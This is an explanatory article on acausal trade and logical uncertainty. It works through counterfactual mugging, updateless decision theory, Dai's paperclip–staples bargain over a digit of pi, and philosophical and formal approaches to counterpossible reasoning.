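# Acausal trade with agents in logically impossible worlds

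## What are acausal trade and uncertainty about mathematics?

Acausal trade is cooperation between agents who cannot interact, each acting on its own model of how the other decides. It is a topic in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and aims. Most discussions place the two parties in distant regions of space or in separate universes. Some decision theorists consider a stranger case in which the partner would exist, or would have something to offer, only if a mathematical fact were different, such as whether a particular digit of pi is even or odd. Whether an agent could gain from such a deal depends on two older problems: why anyone would keep a bargain that nobody can enforce, and how to be reasonably uncertain about something that a calculation would settle.

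### Trade without contact

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, works through an example with two agents, Alice and Bob. No signal can pass between the places where they live. Alice has 10 units of some resource and Bob has 5, and each cares about what happens in both places. Each unit spent on Alice's aims yields her one unit of utility, a measure of how much an agent values an outcome. Bob's returns diminish, so *x* units spent on his aims in one place yield him √(2*x*). If both spend everything on their own aims, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, about 3.16. If Alice instead spends 2 of her units on Bob's aims and Bob spends 3 of his on hers, Alice gets 8 + 3 = 11 and Bob gets √4 + √4 = 4. Both do better because the first few units that Alice spends on Bob's aims yield him a lot of utility.

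Alice cannot see whether Bob has done his part. Whatever he does, she gains 2 by keeping her units, and he has the same incentive. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer cooperating together to defecting together.

An extreme case shows why an agent might still cooperate. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a game between two identical deterministic programs. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. An agent that considers only the causal effects of its act assigns some fixed probability *p* to the other's cooperation. It expects 2*p* from cooperating and 2*p* + 1 from defecting, so it defects. Its copy does the same, and each gets 1. But identical programs in identical situations produce identical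 outputs, so the only possible outcomes are 2 each or 1 each, and an agent that takes this into account cooperates. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that many decision theorists still think it rational to defect against a perfect copy because neither player's act influences the other's, and on that view there is no reason to trade acausally.

Alice and Bob are not copies, but their choices can still be linked if they predict each other, according to the article on acausal trade on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this work first appeared. The agents need not be similar or share any aims, and neither has to be certain that the other exists. Each must predict the other well enough to detect a plan to cheat, in which case it would withhold its own share. Treutlein expects that only superhuman AI systems could predict each other this well.

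A commenter on *Who's afraid of acausal trades*, an informal introduction to the subject, pointed out that acausal trade works only if what the partner expects of an agent depends on what that agent really does, even though nothing passes between them. If the partner is going to deliver anyway, the agent has no reason to give anything in return. The commenter doubted that this condition holds when neither side can ever observe the other, and much of the disagreement over acausal trade centers on that doubt.

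Even writers who accept acausal trade often restrict it to partners who may actually exist. Armstrong (2017), in *Acausal trade*, models agents in separate rooms who never meet and are unsure of one another's existence. The model excludes what Armstrong calls "trade before existence", so an agent has no obligation to further aims it might have had but doesn't. Deals across the two sides of a coin toss drop this restriction. Armstrong warns that dropping it could radically change the nature of acausal trade.

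### Omega's coin

The standard example is a puzzle from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a reliable and perfectly honest predictor, has tossed a fair coin that came up tails, and now asks the agent for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it had predicted that the agent would pay the $100 after tails. The agent learns of the arrangement only after the coin has landed, and will never meet Omega again.

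| | Tails | Heads | Average before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that would pay | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$4,950 |
| Agent that would refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. After tails, paying is worth −$100. Refusing is worth $0 at both points. The payment benefits the same agent in the counterfactual case where the coin landed heads, rather than a partner in another galaxy.

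Paying remains the better policy as long as the chance of heads is above about 1 per cent. Omega also does not have to be infallible. If it predicts payers and refusers correctly with the same probability *q*, the advantage of paying is 5,000 × (2*q* − 1) − 50 dollars, which is positive when *q* exceeds 50.5 per cent.

If the agent had known of the offer in advance, it could have signed a contract with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $1,000 if it ever refused Omega. Nesov rules this out by having the agent learn of the game too late. Someone might also pay out of concern for versions of themselves in other branches of a quantum universe who saw heads and collected the money. To exclude this motive, Nesov asks the reader in a postscript to suppose that the coin is deterministic and lands tails in nearly all branches, so that almost nobody receives the prize.

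Readers disagreed immediately. One commenter asked them to imagine that the coin had landed heads and Omega told them it would have given them $10,000 if its simulation of them had not refused to pay. The commenter argued that anyone would then wish they had been someone who pays, and that because both scenarios are equally likely, one should want to be such a person now. Another replied that the scenarios are not equally likely, because the coin has already landed and the agent has lost.

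Another objection introduces No-mega, an equally honest being that gives $10,000 to exactly those agents who would refuse Omega. If an agent assigns probability *p* to meeting No-mega and 1 − *p* to meeting Omega, the policy of paying has the higher expected value only when 4,950 × (1 − *p*) exceeds 10,000 × *p*, which happens when *p* is below about 0.33. This doesn't refute Nesov's puzzle, which stipulates that the agent meets Omega, but it shows that a policy's value depends on every situation the agent gave weight to beforehand, including those that never arise.

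### Updating and updateless choice

The gap between $4,950 and −$100 comes entirely from updating. An agent starts with a prior, the probabilities it holds before it observes anything. It updates by replacing those with probabilities conditional on what it has seen. Once it has updated on tails, heads has probability zero, so the $10,000 no longer contributes to the expected value.

The two main theories of rational choice, causal and evidential decision theory, both evaluate acts given the observations so far. Causal decision theory selects the act with the best effects, and evidential decision theory selects the act that would be the best news. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, define updatelessness as not conditioning on observations when calculating expected utility. In the simplest notation, an agent that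 updates on an observation *o* picks the act *a* with the highest E[*U* | *a*, *o*], where *U* is utility and E is the expected value. An updateless agent picks the policy π with the highest E[*U* | π], where a policy is a rule that assigns an act to every possible observation. It then does whatever π prescribes for the observation it has made.

Wei Dai (2009) introduced this way of choosing in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, where it applied to single acts. Dai later applied it to whole policies, and LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* illustrates why with another coin toss. The agent sees how the coin fell and chooses between $10 and $20, but gets nothing if a simulation of it, shown the other side, would choose differently. An agent that evaluates each act separately may take the $10 because it expects its counterpart to do so, while an agent that compares policies takes the $20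 whichever way the coin falls.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a card game that has the same structure but doesn't require a being like Omega. Alice receives a high or a low card at random and may show it to Bob, who then states his honest probability that the card is high. She loses $1 if he is certain that it is high, 25 cents if he says one half, and nothing if he is certain that it is low. If her card is low, she is tempted to show it. But Bob understands how she thinks, so if she shows low cards, he will know that a hidden card is high. Showing low cards therefore costs her 50 cents on average, while always hiding her card costs 25. An updateless Alice hides a low card and accepts the loss of 25 cents, because a policy of hiding low cards reduces her loss when her card is high.

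The main argument for choosing in this way appeals to reflective consistency, the property of an agent that would not want to replace its own way of deciding with another. An updating agent lacks this property. The day before, it would agree to be bound to pay Omega, and would even give up to $4,950 for the binding, but after tails it refuses to pay. Soares and Fallenstein find the same instability in their game between copies, where a causal decision theorist about to be copied would rewrite itself to cooperate because that raises its payoff from 1 to 2. According to LessWrong, a causal decision theorist that can commit only after Omega has scanned it declines even while the coin is still hidden, because it regards the prediction as fixed. An updateless agent has no such reason to rewrite itself, because it already acts as it would have wanted to commit itself to act.

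This argument gives an agent that foresees such offers a good reason to become updateless, but it may not give a reason to pay to someone who never had that chance and now knows that the coin fell tails. LessWrong's entry on counterfactual mugging includes Nesov's own remark that the maxim "Rationalists Should Win", which is popular on the site, could count in favour of keeping the money.

Updateless choice also requires the agent's earlier self to foresee every possible situation, with a prior that covers everything the agent might later learn. *Embedded Agency* gives this as the method's main limitation. Such a prior is easy to set for a coin toss, with probability one half on each side, but standard probability theory does not allow the agent to be uncertain about a mathematical fact.

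### Doubt about a digit of pi

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer whose program we know but whose output we don't. We might not know the output because the input came from a coin toss we did not see, or because the program computes whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is even or odd and we have not worked it out. We can work out the digit just by thinking, with no new observation of the world, but we can't learn how the coin fell that way. Uncertainty about the digit is an example of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about a statement that mathematics already settles but that the agent has not yet computed or proved.

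Ordinary probability theory has no place for it. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, lists three rules that make an assignment of probabilities coherent:

- A trivially true statement, written ⊤, has probability 1.
- Equivalent statements have the same probability.
- For any statements *A* and *B*, P(*A*) = P(*A* and *B*) + P(*A* and not *B*).

If the agent is also certain of the axioms of arithmetic, any statement that follows from them is equivalent to ⊤ and so has probability 1. Putting ⊤ for *A* in the third rule gives P(*B*) + P(not *B*) = 1, so any statement that the axioms refute has probability 0. A finite calculation settles each digit of pi, so the axioms either prove or refute "the 87,653rd digit of pi is even". To be coherent, the agent must give that statement probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, before doing any arithmetic. This requirement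 is called logical omniscience. Coherence allows doubt only about statements that the axioms neither prove nor refute.

No real reasoner is like that. Yuan notes that most people asked for the 10^100th digit of pi would give each of the ten possibilities a probability of about one tenth, and nobody has the computing power to do better in a reasonable time. This does not look like a failing. The statistician Leonard Savage complained in 1967 that a person made to bet on a remote digit of pi would have to compute it to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. The philosopher Ian Hacking replied that the difficulty applies to every logical consequence of what a person knows. Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of the problem to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

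One response is to let an agent ignore an implication until it has proved it. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that this doesn't settle what probabilities the agent should have in the meantime. They propose an algorithm, the logical inductor, that improves its probabilities as proofs come in. Dai's 2009 decision theory didn't answer this question either. It assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that would somehow supply the agent's beliefs about mathematics, and Dai listed how to handle such uncertainty as an open problem.

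An agent that is uncertain about a digit of pi can bet on it. A logical coin is a mathematical fact, such as the parity of a distant digit of pi, used in place of a coin toss. The thought experiments usually need a digit that the agent cannot compute when the terms are fixed but can compute later. The trillionth digit is unsuitable because people have already computed it, and the 10^100th is unsuitable because nobody can compute it to settle the bet.

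Before the calculation, such an agent can assign odd and even a probability of one half each, as it would heads and tails. If Omega makes its offer with a logical coin, a variant known as logical counterfactual mugging, the expected value is still $4,950. The two coins differ in whether the other side could have come up. Nesov's coin, though deterministic, would have landed heads if the toss had begun a little differently, but no change in physical conditions could have made an even digit odd. A world where that digit is odd is an impossible world, a way things could not be, because a false mathematical statement holds in it.

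## What is the deal with an agent in a world that mathematics rules out?

Much of the discussion of bargains with such worlds goes back to two thought experiments on LessWrong, one by Vladimir Nesov about an agent and a predictor, and one by Wei Dai about two agents with different aims.

### A digit in place of the coin

*Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (Nesov, 2009) keeps the terms of the earlier puzzle but replaces the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. Omega says it has just found that this digit is 8 and asks for the $100 because 8 is even. It would have awarded the $10,000 only if the digit had been odd. The digit really is 8, so the agent could collect the $10,000 only in an impossible world.

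Nesov meant this to discredit the intuition that a coin could have landed either way but a mathematical truth could not have been different. When an agent considers how a coin might have landed, it replaces one thing it knows with another and works out what it would do. Nesov thinks it can do the same with a digit of pi. One reader took the point to be that someone who doesn't know the millionth digit can still speak meaningfully about both the case where it is odd and the case where it is even.

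The prize can also be in the real world. If Omega used the 10,001st digit instead, which is 5, it would ask for the $100 only in an impossible world, and the agent would receive a real $10,000 only if it would pay in that world. Omega would therefore have to work out what the agent would do if a false statement of arithmetic were true, which Nesov has it do by altering the agent's program. Before the agent knows the digit, it can't tell whether the prize or the request for $100 is in the real world.

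Another reader suspected a trick, because Omega could look up the digit beforehand and make its offer only when the digit is even, to reliably collect $100. Nesov replied that Omega's decision to run the game does not depend on the digit, and that Omega "is not trying to win".

### Paperclips and staples

Dai (2012), in *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, describes a paperclip maximizer, an agent that values nothing except the number of paperclips, and a staples maximizer that cares in the same way about staples. Omega calculates the millionth digit of pi and gives one of them control of a universe:

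- If the digit is odd, the paperclip maximizer controls a universe that can produce 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples.
- If the digit is even, the staples maximizer controls a universe that can produce 10^20 paperclips or 10^10 staples.

Each agent gets control in the universe that would suit the other better. The paperclip maximizer wakes up in control, hears from Omega that the digit is odd, and confirms this with its own calculator. A staples maximizer then asks it to hand over the universe. The staples maximizer argues that, before learning the digit, the paperclip maximizer would have wanted to commit to a deal in which whichever of them had control gave it to the other.

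The millionth digit of pi after the decimal point is 1, according to the University of Exeter's *Pi digits and decimal places*, so the universe where that digit is even is impossible. The staples maximizer making the request is in the actual world and can talk freely with the paperclip maximizer, but it has nothing to offer there. The reward of 10^20 paperclips would have to come from a staples maximizer that has control because the digit is even, and the paperclips would exist only in that impossible world.

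The table gives what each side can expect if each keeps the control it receives, and if they swap.

| | Before either knows the digit, at even odds | Once both know it is odd | Once both know it is even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips, no swap | ½ × 10^10 | 10^10 | 0 |
| Paperclips, swap | ½ × 10^20 | 0 | 10^20 |
| Staples, no swap | ½ × 10^10 | 0 | 10^10 |
| Staples, swap | ½ × 10^20 | 10^20 | 0 |

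The University of Exeter's counts for the first million decimal places add up to 500,252 odd digits and 499,748 even ones, so it is reasonable to assume a 50% chance of each. With those probabilities, the swap makes each side's expected total ten billion times larger. Once both know that the digit is odd, the paperclip maximizer would give up everything it could have made and get nothing in return. If the digit were even, the staples maximizer would be in the same position. Either way, the agent in control has no reason to swap once it knows the digit.

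LessWrong's article *Acausal trade* has an example with the same structure. One agent values time and another values space, and either may be running in an environment rich in what the other values. The agent that values time can achieve little in an environment rich in space, so it runs the other agent there, provided that the other would do the same for it in an environment rich in time. Both environments in this example are ordinary possibilities, whereas mathematics rules out one of the two environments in Dai's problem.

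### When both sides gain

The swap doesn't require even odds or such enormous prizes. Let *p* be both agents' credence that the digit is odd, and therefore that the paperclip maximizer is in control. Let the smaller prize be one unit and the larger *r* units, so that *r* is 10^10 in Dai's version. Assume that each agent values its product in proportion to the quantity, and that each will keep its side of the deal.

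Without the swap, the paperclip maximizer expects *p* units, because it gets one unit if it has control and nothing otherwise. With the swap it gets *r* units if the other agent has control, so it expects (1 − *p*)*r*. It gains from the swap when

(1 − *p*)*r* > *p*, which is to say *p* < *r*/(1 + *r*).

The staples maximizer expects 1 − *p* without the swap and *pr* with it, so it gains when

*pr* > 1 − *p*, which is to say *p* > 1/(1 + *r*).

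Both gain when *p* lies between 1/(1 + *r*) and *r*/(1 + *r*). This range exists only if each agent would get more from the other's universe than from its own (*r* > 1).

If the larger prize is only twice the smaller, *r* = 2 and *p* must lie between 1/3 and 2/3 for both agents to gain. At *p* = 0.6, the swap raises the paperclip maximizer's expectation from 0.6 to 0.8 units and the staples maximizer's from 0.4 to 1.2. At *p* = 0.75, the staples maximizer would still gain, but the paperclip maximizer's expectation would fall from 0.75 to 0.5, so it would refuse.

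With Dai's prizes, *r* = 10^10 and the range runs from 1/(1 + *r*), about one in ten billion, to *r*/(1 + *r*), about 99.99999999 per cent, so almost any doubt about the digit is enough to make the swap worthwhile for both agents. But the range never includes 0 or 1, however large *r* is, so no finite prize makes the swap worthwhile for both once they are certain of the digit.

The possibility that its calculator and Omega both made a mistake doesn't make the deal worthwhile for the paperclip maximizer. It has control whether or not the calculation was right, and it gets the large prize only where the staples maximizer has control. As another reader noticed, Omega's announcement already reveals the digit, so the calculation adds little. The relevant *p* is therefore the credence that the agents had, or would have had, before learning who was in control.

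That credence also depends on how Omega chose the digit. Another reader contrasted an Omega that picks a position in pi at random with one that searches for a round-numbered position where the digit is odd. An agent that knew of the search would expect an odd digit before calculating anything, and its *p* would be close to 1.

Certainty can remove the reason to trade insurance. Hatchondo (2005), in *The Value of Information with Heterogeneous Agents and Partially Revealing Prices*, describes the standard case, with two agents, one good, and two possible states of the world whose probabilities both agents know. The agents trade to share the risk if the market opens before anyone knows the state, but not if it opens after a public announcement of the state, so the announcement can leave them worse off. This is the Hirshleifer effect, named after the economist who formalized it. It may influence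 what people want to know. In a survey Hatchondo cites, 57 per cent of people with relatives who had a hereditary form of breast and ovarian cancer declined a free genetic test, and one reason they gave was that they might lose their health insurance.

The calculation for Dai's agents is the same, although one of their two states is impossible. But they have no contract. Someone who buys insurance before the news arrives is still covered afterwards, because the insurer has to honour the policy. The paperclip maximizer never had a chance to sign anything, and Dai leaves open whether it should act as if it had. Dai also asks how far such a principle would extend, and whether it would cover deals that an agent would have made if it didn't know that the first digit of pi is odd, or that 1 + 1 = 2. The range above doesn't settle this, because any fact falls inside it for a sufficiently ignorant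 agent.

Dai gives a more practical case in which two people are building an AI together and negotiating over its goals. They don't know how powerful it will be or how efficiently it could serve each of them, and Dai counts these as logical facts they haven't worked out yet. They could agree now on a weighted average of their aims, with weights that will probably look wrong later. Or they could give the AI both sets of aims and have it choose the weights by a formal bargaining rule once it knows more. Waiting makes the weights better informed, but by then one person may know that the other's agreement is no longer needed. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) makes a similar case about agreements on the world after artificial general intelligence (AGI). Some deals benefit everyone only while the parties share their uncertainty, so the parties would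 have to make these deals before they have had time to reflect seriously.

### A predictor and a trading partner

Later writers have often treated the two problems as one. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) says Dai's problem seems equivalent to a counterfactual mugging in which the agent can't calculate the digit when it chooses how it will decide, but can when the offer comes. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), from a meeting at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also presents its logical counterfactual mugging as a variant of Dai's problem.

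For the agent that has to give something up, the arithmetic is the same, with *r* = 100 because Omega's prize is 100 times the payment. But the mugging has no lower limit on the credence that the digit is even. An agent certain that the digit is odd would be glad to be one that pays, since it would collect $10,000 and never face the request. Dai's problem has a lower limit because the staples maximizer must gain too, whereas Omega doesn't need to gain anything.

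The thought experiment stipulates that Omega rewards an agent that would pay, but nothing in Dai's problem guarantees that the staples maximizer would give up its universe if the digit were even. When one reader asked whether the paperclip maximizer knows that its counterpart would decide as it does, the reply was that the problem implied this, and that there is no point in trading with an unknown algorithm.

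The two agents face a prisoner's dilemma, as other readers pointed out. With *r* = 2 and even odds, each expects 1 unit if both would hand over control and 0.5 if neither would. If only one would, that agent expects nothing and the other expects 1.5. Alice and Bob are in a similar position in Treutlein's example, except that they both exist.

The paperclip maximizer therefore has to ask how much its own policy affects the chance that the staples maximizer would reciprocate. Let *d* be that difference: the probability that the staples maximizer would hand over control if the paperclip maximizer would, minus the probability that it would do so anyway. Handing over then costs *p* units and brings in (1 − *p*)*rd*. At even odds it is worthwhile only if *d* is greater than 1/*r*:

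- With *r* = 2, the paperclip maximizer's policy must raise the chance of reciprocation by more than 50 percentage points.
- With *r* = 100, as in Nesov's problem, one percentage point is enough.
- With Dai's prizes, one part in ten billion is enough.

Dai's huge numbers make the deal look easier than it would be at ordinary stakes. If *d* is zero, no prize is large enough to make the deal worthwhile.

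The two problems also differ in what the agents must work out for themselves. Nesov's mugging problem is incomplete until someone says how Omega judges an agent's behaviour in the false case, as a reader of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* complained. Dai replied that the bargaining problem seems to escape this complaint, because Omega only calculates a digit and hands out control. Another participant objected that a fair deal still depends on how the staples maximizer would assess the paperclip maximizer in the impossible world, which is much the same question. Dai accepted that the agents must answer it, but as part of solving the bargaining problem, whereas in the mugging the answer is part of stating the problem.

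Only Dai's problem is trade in the ordinary sense. Both agents have their own aims, both can expect beforehand to gain, and each must choose to do its part, even though, as with a bet, only one of them ever has to deliver. In Nesov's problem, the same agent pays in one situation and collects in another, and Omega runs the scheme without wanting anything from it. A passage in *Who's afraid of acausal trades* makes a similar distinction. An agent is already mostly coordinated with itself across the situations it might be in, and choosing a policy without updating makes good use of that coordination. Choosing a policy this way doesn't help establish coordination between separate agents that had not previously considered one another.

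One reader of Dai's problem thought that agents who did share a way of deciding wouldn't need Omega. The paperclip maximizer should give up control as soon as it learned, from Omega or from cosmological research, that its universe could hold more staples than paperclips. The staples maximizer wouldn't have to ask. The reader found this conclusion very counterintuitive, and added that no human could persuade them to accept such a proposal, because they could never know that the other person would have done the same in their place.

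## What would have happened if a digit of pi had been different?

When the digit is odd, Omega pays the $10,000 only to an agent that would have handed over $100 if the digit had been even. The paperclip maximizer gains from its bargain only if the staples maximizer would have given up a universe that mathematics rules out. Both conditions are logical counterfactuals, which philosophers call counterpossibles: claims about what would be the case if a false mathematical statement were true. On the standard philosophical account, all such claims are true, so even an agent that would never pay meets Omega's condition.

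### Counterpossibles in philosophy

Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed the standard account in the 1960s and 1970s. On their view, "if A were the case, B would be the case" is true when B holds in the possible worlds where A holds that are most similar to the actual one. If A is impossible, it holds in no possible world, so there is no possible world where A holds and B fails, and the claim is trivially true whatever B is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* (2009) uses the example of Thomas Hobbes squaring the circle, which is impossible. On the standard account, it is true both that mathematicians would have been amazed if Hobbes had managed it and that they would not have been.

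Most people would accept the first of these claims and reject the second, which is the main argument that not all counterpossibles are trivial. Mathematicians seem to make such distinctions in their work. Soto, in *On the use of impossible worlds*, imagines asking a mathematician what would have happened if Fermat's Last Theorem had been false. The mathematician answers that elliptic curves of a certain strange shape would exist. It also follows that 1 = 0, but that would not be a helpful answer. Tanaka and Sandgren, in *The Many Faces of Impossibility* (2024), give an argument that depends less on intuition. Logicians who disagree about which logic is correct must be able to work out what would follow if a rival were right, even if they think the rival's view is impossible.

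Timothy Williamson defends the standard account because rejecting it means giving up principles that ordinary counterfactual reasoning relies on. One of them is that if A could not hold without B, then B would hold if A did. An impossible A cannot hold at all, so it cannot hold without B, whatever B is, and the principle makes every counterpossible true. Williamson thinks we should not trust our instinct that some counterpossibles about Hobbes are false. Some defenders of impossible worlds preserve the principle for every possible A by treating all impossible worlds as further from the actual world than any possible world is.

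Whoever is right about ordinary language, Omega can't use trivial truths to decide which agents to reward. Suppose the digit is odd. On the standard account, it is true both that the agent would have paid if the digit had been even and that it would have refused. If Omega rewards every agent that would have paid, it rewards them all. If it withholds the prize from every agent that would have refused, it rewards none. Either way, the agent's policy makes no difference to the prize, so the agent has no reason to pay.

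Impossible worlds allow a more useful answer but don't determine what it is. In the simple version that Tanaka and Sandgren set out, each sentence gets its truth value separately at an impossible world, so "p" can be true there while "p or q" is false. The digit is therefore even in some worlds where the agent pays and in others where it refuses. The answer depends on which of these worlds are closest to the actual one, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, extending closeness to impossible worlds is not trivial.

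Soto doubts that any fixed formalism could determine what would have happened if a digit of pi had been different. Soto thinks that counterfactuals summarize patterns a reasoner has noticed in the actual world, and that impossible worlds are useful because they force people to revise their existing formalisms. If Soto is right, Omega and the agent could disagree about what would have happened without either being mistaken.

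A more practical approach comes from work on mathematical explanation. Some North American cicadas have life cycles of 13 or 17 years, and some philosophers think the fact that these numbers are prime helps to explain why. To test such an explanation, one can ask what would have happened to the cicadas if 13 had not been prime. Tanaka and Sandgren describe a procedure with three steps:

1. Hold as much of number theory fixed as possible.
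2. Change one thing, for example by stipulating that 2 × 6 = 13.
3. Work out the consequences for whatever was not held fixed.

In *How Mathematics Can Make a Difference*, Baron, Colyvan and Ripley (2017) stress that anyone evaluating a counterfactual must specify what they hold fixed. Ordinary multiplication gives 2 × 6 = 12, so supposing a different product leads to a contradiction unless one also changes the rule for multiplication or allows an exception to it.

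### Surgery on the agent's program

Nesov's proposal follows the same pattern but changes the agent's program instead of arithmetic. With the 10,001st digit, which is 5, Omega must work out whether the agent would pay if the digit were even. Suppose that the agent runs this program:

`if Is_Odd(Pi(n)) then Give("$100")`

Here `Pi(n)` calculates the *n*th digit. With *n* = 10,001 it returns 5, `Is_Odd(5)` returns true, and the program gives $100. If Omega simply ran the program, it would conclude that the agent pays. But this agent pays only when the digit is odd, which is not what Omega needs to know. Omega therefore replaces the whole expression `Is_Odd(Pi(n))` with the opposite of its true value:

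`if false then Give("$100")`

The altered program gives nothing, so Omega withholds the prize. The table shows what happens to three different programs when the digit is 5.

| Rule in the program | Output as written | Output after surgery | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give $100 if the digit is odd | $100 | Nothing | None |
| Give $100 if the digit is even | Nothing | $100 | $10,000 |
| Give $100 in either case | $100 | $100 | $10,000 |

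The surgery does not lead to a contradiction, because Omega runs a different program, which is as consistent as the original, and never assumes that 5 is even. However, an agent that knows Omega does this may wonder whether it is the altered copy.

A tossed coin is easier to handle because it appears in the program as a single variable, `Coin`, which Omega can replace with "tails". The parity of a digit is calculated, and the calculation might be spread through the code in a form nobody would recognize. Nesov also suggests treating *n* as the variable and replacing 10,001 with 10,000, where the digit is 8. This requires no false arithmetic, but it shows what the agent would do about a different digit.

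Dai asked what Omega should do if the "coin" were the parity of 0. No obvious change to a program would make 0 odd and leave everything else working. Dai concluded that a program's source code does not determine what it would do if 0 were odd, so the answer must depend on arbitrary details of how Omega works. An agent that knew those details could rewrite itself to make Omega reach the profitable answer. If such problems count, Dai argued, no decision procedure is reflectively consistent, because for every procedure some Omega would give the agent a reason to change it.

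Nesov replied that some facts are just harder to isolate than others. Little of what an agent knows depends on the 10,000th digit of pi, so Omega can find the relevant calculation and change its result. The fact that 1 is odd affects far more of the agent's thinking, so changing it would be difficult, and how to do it would not be at all obvious. Nesov still expected the idea to extend to such cases.

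A third participant asked what 13 × 3 would be if 3 × 3 were 8. Someone doing long multiplication in decimal would add 8 to 30 and get 38. Someone working in binary would never use the product 3 × 3 and would still get 39. Nesov answered that the questioner must first say which 3 × 3 they mean, because the fact has to be located somewhere in the system before anyone can change it. This makes the question precise, but it also means that two correct methods of multiplication give different answers.

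### An even digit and a report of an even digit

Dai pointed out that there is an objective answer to a similar question, namely what the agent would do if someone told it that the digit was even. Omega can find the answer by running the agent's program with that message as input. This involves nothing impossible, since anyone can be told something false about arithmetic.

For an agent that can calculate the digit, the difference matters a great deal. Suppose the agent pays only when its own calculation contradicts what Omega tells it. If the digit is odd, Omega tells a simulated copy of the agent that the digit is even. The copy calculates that the digit is odd and pays, so Omega gives the real agent $10,000. If the digit is even, Omega asks the real agent for $100. The agent's calculation agrees with Omega, so it refuses. If odd and even are equally likely, this policy earns an average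 of 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000, which is $50 more than always paying, and the agent never loses money.

Now suppose Omega considers what would happen if the digit really were even. The agent's calculation would presumably come out even too. The agent would find no conflict and refuse to pay, so it would never collect the prize. The same policy is now worth nothing, while always paying is still worth $4,950.

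Only the second version requires the agent to give something up for the sake of an impossible world, and it is also the one without a clear answer. The reader who called Nesov's problem incomplete was making this point: if the digit is odd, it makes no sense to ask what the agent would have done after verifying that it was even, because a correct verification would have shown that it was odd. Omega could imagine that the agent's verification malfunctioned, but that would involve faulty equipment rather than different arithmetic. Dai's bargaining problem also needs the second version, because the staples maximizer must really control the universe where the digit is even, and its calculator must confirm the digit.

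Code surgery is meant to make the agent's calculation agree with the false digit, so it has to change every part of the agent that affects the answer. *Doubts about Updatelessness* argues that this is hopeless if the agent uses sufficiently varied methods. Such an agent might calculate the digit with standard algorithms, estimate it by random simulation, run the calculation in encrypted form, and use methods that report an error if someone tampers with them. To deceive it about one digit, Omega would also have to change the related facts, then the facts related to those, and so on through all of mathematics.

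The essay imagines two agents, A and B, and a binary digit of pi that is really 1. Both agents would pay only if their own reasoning contradicted Omega. Omega alters the calculations it can find so that the digit comes out as 0. It misses A's because A calculates in an obscure way, so the altered A still believes the digit is 1, notices the conflict and pays. This surgery works on B, which believes the digit is 0 and refuses. Omega therefore rewards A and not B, although they differ only in how they calculate. The essay concludes that the problem is unfair and that "counterlogicals don't exist". The example is a strong objection to surgery as a general definition, but it doesn't rule out a definition that ignores how an agent happens to calculate.

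### A graph of logical facts

Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, wanted logical counterfactuals so that an agent could make ordinary decisions. A deterministic program in a deterministic world will select exactly one act, so it is logically impossible for it to select another. But to compare its options, it must consider what would happen if it did. Any such agent therefore faces this problem, even if nobody offers it a deal about pi.

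Soares and Fallenstein began with the graphs that causal decision theory uses, in which nodes stand for events and arrows show what each event depends on. To evaluate an act, one cuts the arrows leading into the node for the agent's act, sets that node's value, and follows the effects. They added nodes for algorithms. In the prisoner's dilemma between copies, one node for the shared algorithm has arrows to both players' acts, so setting it to "cooperate" makes both cooperate.

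But nobody knows how to construct such a graph from a description of the world. The method would have to recognize the agent's algorithm in an opponent even if it were written in another programming language or deliberately disguised. It would also have to detect imperfect copies. Soares and Fallenstein describe an opponent that does the same as the agent 80 per cent of the time and the opposite otherwise. With the same payoffs as in the game between copies, cooperating with this opponent is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6 and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. An agent whose graph treated the opponent's act as independent of its own would defect.

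It is also unclear how changing one algorithm's node should affect the others. An opponent may base its decision on an imperfect model of the agent, so the two are correlated even though neither program refers to the other. The graph would need a rule for such cases, which Soares and Fallenstein did not have. A node for a digit of pi raises the same problem as code surgery, because someone still has to specify which other mathematical facts change with the digit.

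### Searching for proofs

Soares and Fallenstein also tried to do without the graph. Their alternative uses Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it goes through the available acts and looks for a proof that if the agent takes that act, that outcome follows. It selects the first act that has such a proof.

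In the game between copies, the best outcome for the agent is 3, which it gets only by defecting while the other cooperates. There is no proof that either act leads to that outcome. The next best is 2, and cooperating provably leads to it because the copy will cooperate too. The procedure therefore selects cooperation, without anyone having to specify where in the world the copies are.

The search is not a practical algorithm, because it requires knowing whether a proof exists. Soares and Fallenstein accept this, since they were trying to define the best act rather than compute it. They were more concerned about environments with an element of chance, where there may be no proof that any act leads to a particular outcome. Another difficulty is that in logic "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, so axioms that refute A also prove "if A then B" for every B. This is the principle of explosion,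 and a proof that relies on it in this way is called a spurious proof.

In one example, three acts, High, Med and Low, lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1. The procedure has to find the best act for a program that always selects Low. The axioms prove that this program does not select Med, so they also prove that if it selects Med, the outcome is 3. If the procedure considers Med before High, it finds this proof and wrongly recommends Med.

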